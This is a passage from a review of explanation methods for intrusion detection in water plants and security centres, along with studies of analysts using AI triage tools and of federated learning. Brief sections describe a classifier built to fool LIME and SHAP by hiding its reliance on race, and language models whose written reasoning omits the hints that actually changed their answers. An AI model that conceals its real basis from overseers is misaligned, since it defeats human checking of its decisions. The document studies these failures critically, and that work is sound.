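Each neural detector uses a window of the last 50 seconds. If it raises an alarm ten seconds into an attack, four-fifths of the window predates the attack, so the window contains little trace of the manipulation. If it raises the alarm minutes later, the rest of the plant has already responded. In one SWaT attack, a false value from the chemical sensor AIT504 shut down the reverse-osmosis stage. The GRU detected the attack more than 100 seconds after it began, when many other readings had also drifted from their expected values.

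Attributions were usually most accurate for alarms between 50 and 99 seconds after an attack started, but only 10 of the CNN's 103 detections fell in that period. When Fung and colleagues instead used the window that began exactly when the attack did, LEMNA's average rank for the CNN improved from 0.246 to 0.112, and LEMNA became the best method for all three networks. An operator can't choose this window during an attack, because its start time isn't known yet, but an investigator can try different windows afterwards in the plant's stored data. LEMNA worked about as well on attacks that the CNN had missed, with an average rank of 0.106.

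The type of component matters as much as the timing. With the CNN and windows that began with the attack, SHAP's average rank was 0.176 for sensors, 0.059 for actuators with a continuous setting and 0.275 for on/off actuators. The on/off actuators probably did worst because the methods treat an on/off valve as if it could take any value in between. This weakness is serious because opening or closing a valve is one of the simplest ways to cause an overflow.

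Attackers can make attribution harder. Manipulating several components at once worsened LEMNA's average rank for the CNN from 0.070 to 0.252. In five simulated attacks, the researchers replaced a constant false value with one that climbed slowly to the same level. The CNN then took 1,232 seconds to raise an alarm instead of 200, and LEMNA's average rank worsened from 0.117 to 0.551, slightly worse than a random order. Five attacks are too few for a precise estimate, but a patient intruder would likely change values slowly.

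Raw error worked best on sensors and at the time of the alarm, while the other methods worked best on actuators with continuous settings. Fung and colleagues therefore combined raw error, saliency maps and LEMNA in an ensemble. For a sensor, the ensemble adds the three scores. For an actuator, it multiplies the saliency map and LEMNA scores by 2.5 before adding. The ensemble beat each single method at most times and did best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. If a tank takes ten minutes to overflow, it is reasonable to wait half a minute for a better list of the components that may have caused the alarm.

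The researchers also asked seven people who work with industrial systems to rate imaginary displays from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of ten components that omitted the culprit 5% of the time averaged 4.29. The same list averaged 2.86 if it omitted the culprit 20% of the time, and 1.57 at 40%. A list of 20 components that omitted the culprit 10% of the time, roughly what the ensemble could achieve, averaged 3.14. Showing all 34 components in the example averaged 2.43, although such a list can never omit the culprit. The ratings suggest that engineers will accept a longer list if it is more reliable, but seven people rating imaginary displays can't establish what would help during an attack.

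### Newer methods on the same plant data

Work since 2025 has improved on these results but has not solved the problem. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, argue that LIME and SHAP concentrate on single components and overlook interactions, such as when a pump's state and a water level are abnormal only in combination. Their method fits a formula with an extra term for every pair of components. The detector caught only eight SWaT attacks on several components, and in these the method ranked a manipulated component first in 25% of cases, compared with 10% for SHAP. Across all the SWaT attacks the detector caught, every method ranked the manipulated component first in less than 7% of cases, and SHAP had a better average rank than the new method (0.291 versus 0.338, where lower is better).

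The same study found that SHAP ranked the right component first 71% of the time on single-component attacks in WADI. A plant operator would expect far too much of SHAP after reading only this result, and might dismiss the method after reading only the SWaT result.

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, identify a flaw in SHAP. It removes a reading by substituting a value from normal operation, without checking whether that value fits the other readings. The tank might appear full just after the pump has emptied it, and because this state was absent from the detector's training data, the detector's output for it means little. Their method takes the replacement from three normal periods in which the other readings resembled the current ones. This probably works less well when an attack has already disturbed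 much of the plant, since few normal periods will then resemble the current one.

Mishra and colleagues measured what share of the manipulated components appeared among the top three. On SWaT, SHAP found 5.5%, ShaTS, another recent method, found 39.3%, and the better version of their own method found 53.7%. Picking three of the 51 components at random would find 5.9%, so SHAP was no better than guessing here. It did better in Avdalović and colleagues' test, which used a different detector and applied SHAP in another way. A buyer can therefore learn little about how well a method will work from its name alone. Mishra and colleagues also tried their method on a working blast furnace with over 100 sensors and report strong agreement with known failures, but they give no figures, and one of them works for the company involved.

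*ShaTS* (2025) groups all of a sensor's readings in a window before it calculates Shapley values, whereas ordinary SHAP scores each reading separately and adds up the scores later. When the sensor AIT504 was attacked, ordinary SHAP gave it only 17.8% of the importance and spread the rest over many others. Neither method identified the valve MV303 when it was attacked, but ShaTS gave most of the importance to MV301, another valve in the same stage of treatment, which would at least direct an engineer to the right part of the plant.

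*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports a more misleading result. It bases explanations on attention, the weights a network uses to combine its inputs. Its detector raised an alarm during an attack on pump P102, so the detection counts as correct if judged by timing alone. However, the components it flagged were in the third and sixth stages of the plant, and P102 is in the first.

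### Trees that exposed shortcuts

Explanations have a better record when used to inspect a model before anyone relies on it. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) built Trustee, a program that uses a model and its training data to produce a surrogate decision tree. The tree is meant to match the model closely while staying short enough to read, and it comes with a report to help engineers judge the model. They applied Trustee to published network-security models that other researchers could reproduce. The trees exposed models that had learned shortcuts, relied on accidental correlations, or were likely to fail on traffic unlike their training data.

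A shortcut is an easy clue that happens to separate the classes in one recording. If all the attacks in a recording came from a single computer, a model might identify them by a setting in that computer's packets and learn nothing about attacks. It would still score very well on the test data, which contain the same clue. The tree's first split would be on that setting, and a network engineer would see the problem at once. The store address that Arp and colleagues found among an Android classifier's strongest signals is one such shortcut.

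Explanation works here because the task is easier than diagnosing an alarm. The engineer has days instead of minutes, and one absurd rule near the top of the tree is enough to raise suspicion. The engineer can then easily check the suspicion without trusting the tree, by removing the clue that the rule uses from the data and seeing whether the model's accuracy falls sharply.

A sensible-looking decision tree is much weaker evidence of what the model relied on. If a tree agrees with a model on 99% of a million connections, the two disagree on 10,000. If ten of the million connections are attacks, all ten could be among those 10,000.

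Jacobs and colleagues say that network operators hesitate to deploy models whose decisions they don't understand, and these findings suggest that the operators' caution is often justified. Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, including several members of the same team, go further in an editorial, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, and warn that AI is causing a credibility crisis in networking research. The editorial is opinion and did not go through peer review.

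### Disagreement, deception and a proof

Different methods can give different answers about the same prediction even when each is accurate. Suppose either the level or the flow reading alone would raise the alarm score from 0.1 to 0.9, and both together also give 0.9. Removing either one leaves the score at 0.9, so a method that removes one reading at a time gives each a share of 0. A method that adds one reading to a normal state gives each 0.8, and Shapley values give each 0.4. Someone who wants to play down a particular sensor can choose the method that gives it the smallest share.

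The same thing happens with real detectors. In a worked example included with Fung and colleagues' software, the manipulated component of one SWaT attack ranked first by raw error, fourth by saliency map, seventh by LEMNA and tenth by SHAP when the window began with the attack. At the time of the alarm, it ranked third, fifteenth, ninth and fifteenth, respectively. An operator who saw all four rankings could not tell which to follow.

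A dishonest supplier can also manipulate explanations. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Both methods learn about a model by sending it altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real case. The researchers built a classifier that recognised such inputs and answered them with a harmless rule, while it judged real people by race. The explanations then pointed to the harmless rule. A vendor could hide an embarrassing dependence in an industrial product in the same way, although honest mistakes are surely far more common. Methods that send only realistic inputs should be harder to fool with this trick. (Explanations can also help outside attackers, which is a separate problem.)

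Better software can't remove every limit of explanation methods. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues studied methods that, like SHAP and integrated gradients, divide the difference between the model's actual score and a baseline score among the inputs. They also required that an input's share for a sum of two models equal the sum of its shares for each model. They proved that, for sufficiently flexible models such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model would respond if an input changed.

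An example with a single reading shows how this can happen. Suppose the alarm score is 0.2 at both the baseline level of 500 millimetres and the actual level of 800, and no other reading has changed. The shares must add up to zero, so the level gets a share of zero. Yet at 805 millimetres the score might jump to 0.9 or stay at 0.2. The theorem doesn't rule out that attributions work well on some simple models. In practice, an engineer who wants to know what happens at 805 millimetres should enter that level and run the detector again.

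### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* proposes to avoid these problems. She argues that an explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it. If the explanation sometimes disagrees, people can't fully trust it or the black box. She also finds that a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a complex model when the data has meaningful columns, such as age and number of previous offences, so she rejects the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. She suggests that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well.

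Her first argument works better against surrogates of a whole model than against explanations of single predictions. The Shapley values in the two-sensor example are exact and describe the alarm correctly without being a surrogate model. Durán and Jongsma would add that a proven record can justify relying on a model nobody understands. But neither reply counters her practical proposal, which rules out a black box only where a readable model performs as well. A plant has to try the readable model to find out whether it does.

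Physics is the natural source of readable models in infrastructure, but even experts can fail to write the equations by hand. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues report in *GeCos Replacing Experts* that a group from Singapore's Public Utility Board failed to derive a model of SWaT despite months of work. Even when experts succeed, they may model only part of a plant, such as the water flows, leaving other parts open to attack.

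Their own detector, GeCo, learns the equations from recordings of normal operation. For each sensor and actuator it tries many short formulas, which add or multiply a few other signals, and keeps the one that fits best. For the level of SWaT's first tank it found

level now = 1.0 × previous level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

An engineer can check this without knowing machine learning. The water level changes only when water flows in or out. The two flow factors convert a meter reading into a change of level, and the last number is a small correction. If the inflow meter reads 2.5 and the outflow meter reads 0, the level should rise by 0.489 by the next reading. GeCo raises an alarm when its accumulated prediction errors pass a threshold.

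The equation itself is then the explanation of the alarm, so it necessarily shows what the detector relied on. Finding the cause can still take work. If the level doesn't rise as predicted, the level sensor or either flow meter may be giving a false reading. To find out which, the engineer needs another equation that uses one of these readings, or has to inspect the tank.

Wolsing and colleagues report that GeCo beat five leading detectors on most measures and matched rules written by experts. Independent evidence is more mixed. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, compared GeCo with four neural detectors by converting all five detectors' errors to a common scale. They set each threshold to flag 1% of normal readings in the training data. On the later SWaT recording, the neural detectors' thresholds flagged between 78% and 80% of normal readings, while GeCo's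 flagged 1.3%. Changes in the plant had affected GeCo, the readable model, far less. However, these thresholds were not the detectors' own alarm rules, so the neural detectors might produce fewer false alarms in use.

Shi and colleagues also calculated how often a randomly chosen attack reading had a larger error than a randomly chosen normal one. On SWaT, GeCo was best at 0.887, and the neural detectors ranged from 0.428 to 0.848. On WADI, GeCo reached only 0.675, while the best neural detector reached 0.886. WADI's size may be part of the reason, since it has more than twice as many components as SWaT. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review, reports that a detector built on a physical simulation performed 23% worse on WADI than on SWaT, and attributes the drop to equations that become unmanageable for a system of that size. By Rudin's own test, there is little reason to use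 a black box at a plant like SWaT, but there may be a good one at a plant like WADI.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model that triages alerts can give a fluent reason for every recommendation, for example that an alert deserves attention because somebody logged in from an unfamiliar country. The model generates this reason the same way it generates any other text, and the reason is not guaranteed to describe the calculation behind the recommendation.

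In the 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, but the reasons they wrote almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints into questions for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, so a buyer in 2026 should ask for the same test on the current product.

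In 2025 the research organisation METR reported a more encouraging result: when a hint was too complicated to use without working it out in writing, the models' reasoning nearly always showed that they had used it. A triage tool that has to piece together an intrusion from ten log entries may therefore give a fairly accurate record of how it did so. A simple bias, such as favouring whichever alarm comes first in the list, is easier to leave out of the written reasoning.

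Security teams can test a written reason much as they would test an attribution. If the assistant cites the login from an unfamiliar country, an analyst can change the country in a copy of the record and run the assistant again. If the alarm stays at the top of the list, the country was not decisive. A reason that names specific records is useful even if unfaithful, because the analyst can open those records and judge the alarm from their contents.

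## Do explanations help operators and analysts decide better?

An explanation can describe a model faithfully without helping its reader decide what to do. Researchers have to test whether it helps by comparing people's decisions with and without it. They measure the results in four ways, and people often switch between these measures when making claims about explanations.

### Trust, agreement, accuracy and time

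Stated trust is how much trust people report in a questionnaire. Agreement is how often their final decision matches the model's recommendation. Accuracy is how often that decision is right, and time is how long they take to reach it.

Only accuracy and time directly affect safety. An operator keeps a tank from overflowing by closing the right valve in time, regardless of how she feels about the detector. Agreeing with the model helps when it is right and does harm when it is wrong. Suppose a model that sorts alarms into real and false is right 80% of the time, and an operator follows it in 80% of cases, regardless of whether it is right. She decides correctly in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. If explanations lead her to follow the model in 95% of cases, again regardless of whether it is right, her accuracy rises to 77%. But she has learned nothing about when the model fails, and she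 now corrects only 5% of its mistakes instead of 20%. Studies therefore need to report accuracy separately for the cases the model got right and those it got wrong.

Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* conflates detector performance with operators' trust and decision-making. Researchers at the University of Bristol added SHAP, LIME and other explanation methods to two detectors for the SWaT water plant. According to the article, this increases operators' trust, and an outside expert adds that it improves the accuracy and efficiency of their decisions. The evidence given is that the two detectors together flagged all but one of 41 attacks, but the article mentions no test with operators.

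### What security practitioners say they want

In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use, manage or build security tools. Most saw wrong classifications, especially false alarms, as a main reason not to adopt machine learning. Few mentioned resistance to deliberate attack as a reason to choose a tool. The interviewees didn't find hand-written rules reliably easier to interpret than machine learning, particularly when somebody else had written the rules.

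The interviewers showed four kinds of explanation: the features that mattered most, the model's confidence, similar past cases, and the history of the file or computer. Of the 18 interviewees, 14 to 16 thought each kind would help, while two thought none would be enough. Ten wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the attack itself. Nobody mentioned the confidence score for the second purpose. An analyst who already believes an alert still needs to know who is attacking, what they did before and which addresses to block, which a list of influential features seldom shows.

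The interviewees' main worry was that explanations would create more work. One said everyone they knew investigated an alert before acting on it, so an explanation may just give analysts more to read. Another feared that a wrong explanation would lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Interviews can't show how often that happens, or whether the explanations people like actually help them.

### More agreement, whether the model is right or wrong

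In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a flaw in earlier experiments that seemed to favour explanations. In each one, the model alone was more accurate than the people it was helping. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87% of the time. An explanation could raise people's accuracy in such a test just by leading them to accept the model's answers more often.

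They therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, kept about 100 for each condition. Some judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, and others answered 20 logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Everyone who had the model's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer.

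On the beer reviews, unassisted people were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer reached 88%, about the same. The other two tasks showed the same pattern, and explanations written by a person were not significantly better than those produced by software.

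The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes there were obvious to people, who may have learned to ignore the model.

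Judging beer reviews for a few dollars is very different from defending a network. But the experiment was large and compared explanations with a confidence score, a simple alternative that most models can already provide. Many later studies lack that comparison.

### A trial with 167 security analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the strongest recent test with professionals. Bono works for Microsoft and tested a Microsoft product, a language-model agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Each of 167 security analysts classified 25 real emails as malicious or harmless, with higher pay for speed and accuracy. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and could open a short written reason for it. A third group received the emails in the agent's order but didn't know the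 agent existed.

The agent had made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, so Bono planted some. He created each miss by labelling a malicious email harmless and attaching a plausible reason based on a similar harmless email. Each analyst saw one planted miss and one planted false alarm.

| Type of email | Correct without the agent | Correct with its verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | 82% | 88% |
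| Harmless, agent right | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, agent wrong | 52% | 46% |
| Malicious, agent wrong | 83% | 54% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. These figures imply that accuracy across the whole queue rose from about 68% to 83%. But the analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% in the control group. Overall accuracy hides such misses, because an analyst who called all 25 emails harmless would still have scored 80%.

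In the paper's headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that, as in the product's normal use, analysts never see the emails it has cleared. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and reasons. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the factor falls to 3.1.

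Bono's figures suggest that analysts would catch more malicious emails if they also reviewed those the agent clears, although he concludes that there is little point because they mostly agree with the agent anyway. Analysts catch 88% of the malicious emails the agent flags and 54% of those it clears. If the agent recognises 80% of malicious emails, analysts who review everything catch about 81% (0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 54%), while those who see only the flagged emails catch about 70%. The second group reads only a fifth as many emails, so a company with a long backlog might reasonably accept the lower catch rate.

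The trial can't isolate the effect of explanations, because the analysts who could read them also saw the AI's verdict. The verdict alone might have misled them just as often.

### Smaller studies and a working security centre

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining an assistant's recommendation. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation.

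| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 |
| Counterfactual ("if this address were not on a threat list...") | 78% | 21.2 |
| Confidence, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 |

Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Counterfactuals took the most mental effort. The study's "trust calibration" score comes from a trust questionnaire, so it measures stated trust. Every condition included an explanation, and Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, does not report how often the assistant was right. The results may help a designer choose between explanations, but they don't establish that any of them is better than none.

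*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that in an earlier Microsoft trial with 149 novices, participants worked 26% faster and were 7% more accurate with Security Copilot, the company's language-model assistant. The survey notes that Microsoft was evaluating its own product and that nobody has independently repeated the trial.

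Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, gave up experimental control to study real work. Two researchers spent 14 months as analysts in a university's security centre, where they built an assistant that gathers evidence on an alert and drafts the report. Six other analysts then chose when to use it, on a total of 108 alerts.

At first the assistant described in text what it had found in other security tools. Analysts used it on only three alerts in about four weeks, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. After the researchers added screenshots of the original pages, analysts used the assistant much more, although its analysis had not changed. A language model can invent a description of a search result, but this one could not produce the screenshots, so analysts could check its claims against them at a glance.

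The analysts reused at least part of the assistant's text in 91% of their reports but kept its verdict in only 67%, so measuring reused text alone would have greatly overstated their agreement. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, based on their own estimates of how long the work takes by hand. Nobody independently checked the verdicts, so the study did not measure accuracy. Analysts reached a more serious verdict than the assistant in only two cases, which could mean that it missed very little or that nobody noticed what it missed.

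Few studies have tested professionals at close to a normal workload. Bono's analysts worked at a realistic pace, but only for about an hour. Banstola and colleagues observed real work but did not know the right answers. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a test of confidence displays with 40 people, 15 of them practitioners, but leaves running it to future work. *ContextBuddy* (2025) reports a user study of an aid that picks out the most relevant information about an alert, but the participants were not experts.

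### Control rooms have even less evidence

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid control rooms as still at an early stage. GridOptions, one of the first tools in service, offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded network and lets them choose.

Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked air traffic controllers to think aloud while they watched two programs direct simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that each program treated as relevant to a decision. In one case, a program treated a faster aircraft as likely to catch up with a slower one. The controllers saw that it was gaining at only 12 knots and recognised that the program was too cautious. In another case, they could not work out why the program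 was still steering an aircraft that should have been flying its own route.

The controllers' trust depended on whether the programs controlled traffic well, and it fell when a program repeatedly failed to plan ahead. This is how calibrated trust should develop, and it suggests that a good display can help experts find a program's faults. The paper gives neither the number of controllers nor any measure of their accuracy or speed, so it can't show that the display would make air traffic safer.

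*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 92 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant. It compared four levels of support, the highest of which included an AI system, and one scenario flooded the operators with alarms. The setting suits the question, but most participants were chemical engineering students, and the experiment tested AI support as a whole rather than its explanations. The evidence from plant engineers is even weaker, since the seven in Fung and colleagues' survey only rated imaginary displays.

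### How people stop checking

An explanation can lead to over-reliance if it makes people stop checking too early. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a review that opens with praise and ends with complaints. If the software highlights the opening sentence as its reason for "positive", a reader may stop there. Similarly, an analyst may not examine the link in a phishing email if the software cites a genuine-looking logo and footer as its reasons for "harmless".

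Participants in a study by Bansal and colleagues over-relied on explanations even though they were told after every answer whether they were right, which normally corrects over-reliance. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert may hear nothing for months, so she has less chance to learn. Requiring a person to approve every action won't help much if they have come to approve without thinking.

Alarm fatigue has two causes that need different remedies. First, there are more alerts than anyone can investigate properly. Second, when nearly every alert is false, people come to expect false alarms, and each alert they dismiss without consequence reinforces the habit. Explanations help with the volume of alerts only if they let people clear them faster. They can change people's expectations if they distinguish the usual false alarms from other alerts.

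Removing alerts is sometimes simpler than explaining them. In the university's security centre, the assistant was unsure about 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from the same detection rule, which reacted to a service that makes computers reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students commonly use this service on their own computers, but the assistant didn't. Adding one line about this to the rule or to the assistant's instructions could have spared the analysts from reading most of the 26 harmless alerts.

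Loss of manual skill takes longer to appear. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge explained that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them the unusual cases that demand the most skill. Amazu and colleagues describe operators who are "out of the loop" after long periods of passive monitoring and must suddenly take over when the automation fails. An operator who used to trace a faulty level reading every week may do so once a year after the company installs a good detector. Explanations might slow the decline by showing her how to reason about the plant, or speed it up by sparing her that reasoning. The trials cannot settle this, because measuring lost skill would mean testing people without the tool after months of using it, and Bansal and colleagues' participants worked for about 15 minutes.

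### Designs that try to keep people thinking

Showing uncertainty is the simplest remedy, and in Bansal and colleagues' experiment it worked as well as a full explanation. They also adapted the explanation to the model's confidence, giving reasons only for the recommended answer when confidence was high and adding reasons for the alternative when it was low. People then agreed less often with doubtful recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts the model's recommendation still has to find the right answer.

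Expressing uncertainty also becomes less useful if a tool does it too often. Analysts at the university deleted the assistant's statements of uncertainty from 26 of the 108 reports. Kshirsagar recommends that the system act alone when its confidence is high and refer the case to a person when it is low. This saves people's attention, but it leaves confident mistakes unexamined, and attackers will try to cause such mistakes.

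Another approach is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the model's. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues with 199 online participants, compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people decide first, wait for the recommendation or request it. These designs reduced over-reliance on the model, but people liked the most effective ones least, so user satisfaction is a bad way to choose between them.

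Deciding first also takes time, and an analyst with hundreds of alerts can't form a careful opinion on each. A company could require analysts to decide first on a random sample of alerts, which would keep them in practice and show how often they disagree with the tool.

Explanations on request let people spend time where they think it is needed. Some of Mink and colleagues' interviewees asked for this, and it was the most accurate design in Rajhans's study. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) similarly reserves a detailed replay of the program's decisions for training and validation because it would burden controllers during routine work. But people must suspect a problem before they ask, and they have no reason to when the program makes a confident, ordinary-looking mistake.

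### Forty seconds out of two minutes

Suppose an analyst spends two minutes on each alert, roughly the pace in Bono's trial, and gets through 240 alerts in an eight-hour shift. (The paper labels its times per email as seconds, but they add up only as minutes.) If a new tool adds an explanation that takes 40 seconds to read, and she reads it on top of her usual checks, each alert takes 160 seconds. She then gets through 180 alerts and leaves 60 unread.

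The explanation can make up for the time it adds by shortening the analyst's checks. It has to save an average of 40 seconds per alert, so if it helps with only half the alerts, it must save 80 seconds on each of those. It can't save more than the two minutes a check takes, so an explanation that helps with fewer than one alert in three takes more time than it saves.

An explanation can also justify its reading time by improving her decisions. Suppose it saves no time, 1% of alerts are real, and she catches 60% of the real ones she reads. Without explanations she catches 240 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 1.44 attacks a shift. With them she reads only 180 alerts, of which 1.8 are real, so she has to catch 80% of those to do as well. Whatever her catch rate was without explanations, it must rise by a third to offset the alerts she doesn't reach. If it was already above 75%, that is impossible because it would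 have to exceed 100%.

A rise from 60% to 80% is a lot to expect. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict and reason caught 6 percentage points more of the malicious emails the agent had flagged, but 29 points fewer of those it had cleared. At those rates, showing analysts the verdict and reason improves detection only if the agent flags more than about 83% of malicious emails, even before counting the time analysts spend reading them.

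The required catch rate falls to 67% if the tool puts the most suspicious alerts first, so that the 60 unread alerts contain only a tenth of the attacks. It also falls if analysts open explanations only when they need them. An analyst who opens one explanation in five spends an average of 8 seconds per alert, reads 225 alerts and needs a catch rate of 64%, provided she picks the right ones to open.

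She could instead keep to two minutes per alert by cutting her own checks to 80 seconds. She would then reach every alert, but would have a third less time to find out whether an explanation is wrong.

A company can test whether explanations help its analysts by switching them on and off for randomly chosen shifts and comparing the share of attacks caught, counting unread ones as missed. To tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 80% with reasonable confidence, it needs about 80 attacks under each condition, or 160 in total. At 2.4 real alerts a shift, one analyst would need about 67 shifts to encounter that many. The company can shorten the test by planting harmless simulated attacks, but if it plants too many, the analyst will start to expect attacks and check more carefully than usual.

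## Can organisations train a shared model without pooling their data?

A security team may see 160 attacks in a few months, but a water plant may run for years without one. Utilities could combine their records to get more examples of attacks, but most are unwilling or not allowed to share them. Federated learning is meant to let them train a shared model while each keeps its own records.

### Why utilities and security teams keep data to themselves

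A recording of a plant's sensors and valves reveals how the plant works, and a rival could use it to estimate output or spot a failing machine. Thwe, Presekal and Ştefanov (2026) point out in *Federated Deep Packet Inspection for Intrusion Detection in Interconnected Power Grids* that substation traffic often contains control commands and device details that would help an intruder plan an attack. They add that privacy and governance rules make it impractical for grid operators to exchange raw traffic, especially across borders. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* notes that water companies in the European Union have duties under NIS2, the EU's cyber-security directive for essential services. A security team's logs also record what named employees did, and sometimes a breach that the company hasn't made public.

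Even companies whose equipment is physically connected keep their data apart. *Federated Learning-Based State Estimation for Integrated Transmission–Distribution Networks*, a Delft University of Technology thesis, explains that the operators of long-distance and local power grids cannot freely pool measurements, archives or network details, although both would benefit from a consistent picture of the voltages.

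A single plant has almost no labelled attacks to train a classifier on. It also operates in a narrow range of conditions, so even an anomaly detector could learn from other plants what normal operation looks like in conditions its own plant hasn't experienced, such as a very dry summer.

Thwe and colleagues also hope that federated training will help operators detect coordinated attacks that none of them can recognise alone, because the events look legitimate at each substation. Federated training isn't enough by itself, since the finished model still receives only one substation's traffic. Their model also classifies one packet at a time, so it can't link harmless-looking events in two countries. To detect such attacks, the operators would have to exchange alarms as well as model updates.

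### One round of training

The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed at Google for data on mobile phones. Each round has four steps:

1. The coordinator sends the current model to the participants, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own data, usually making several passes.
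3. Each participant sends back the new parameter values and keeps the data.
4. The coordinator averages the values, weighting each participant by its number of records. The result is the model for the next round.

For K participants, where participant k has n_k of the n records and arrives at the value w_k, the new value is

w = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Suppose three water companies have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, and their training gives one parameter the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. The weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the shared value is

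0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.56

The coordinator does the same for every other parameter. A simple average would have given 0.43, so the largest company pulls the result towards its own value.

All participants have to start each round from the same model, because two networks can do the same job with quite different parameters, and averaging those parameters can produce a model that doesn't work. For example, a tiny model that multiplies its input by two parameters in turn gives the same output with 2 and 3 as with −2 and −3, but averaging the parameters gives a model that multiplies everything by zero. McMahan and colleagues saw this effect when they averaged two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from different random starting points. When both networks started from the same point, the average was better than either network.

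A plant needs little computing power or bandwidth to take part in federated learning. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, ten simulated participants trained a water-plant detector for 25 rounds in 17 seconds on one ordinary computer, and each update was about 0.4 megabytes.

Weighting organisations by how many records they hold assumes that larger datasets are better. *Federated Naive Bayes with Real Mixture of Gaussians and Institutional Governance Regularization* (2026) describes a method that instead learns the weights, guided by scores for how well each organisation governs its systems. On three network traffic datasets, this raised macro-F1 by only 0.027 on average over weighting by size. The gain was statistically significant in 74% of the 94 configurations.

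### Three pumps and one average

The shared value of 0.56 may suit none of the three companies. Suppose the parameter is the rate, in millimetres a second, at which a running pump lowers the tank level. Each company uses a detector that adds up the model's errors and raises an alarm when they reach 5 millimetres. For the company with 1,000 records, the shared model is off by 0.36 millimetres a second, so it causes a false alarm after 14 seconds of pumping. The other two companies get false alarms after 31 and 36 seconds. Before the coordinator averaged the rates, each company had the right one for its own pump. The company with 1,000 records is worst off, although it had the most to gain from joining because it has the least data.

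Pooling the records wouldn't have helped, since a single rate fitted to all 10,000 records is also 0.56. The mistake is using one rate for three pumps. A larger pooled model that was also given the pump each record came from could learn all three rates.

Federated averaging can also cause client drift, in which each participant's model moves towards whatever suits its own data. If each participant calculated one correction from all its data before averaging, the average would equal the correction from pooled training. McMahan and colleagues let participants make many corrections before each average because this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, but it also gives the models time to drift. A substation whose data includes only port scans and malware can train its copy to treat every attack as one of those two, and nothing in its data will correct the error.

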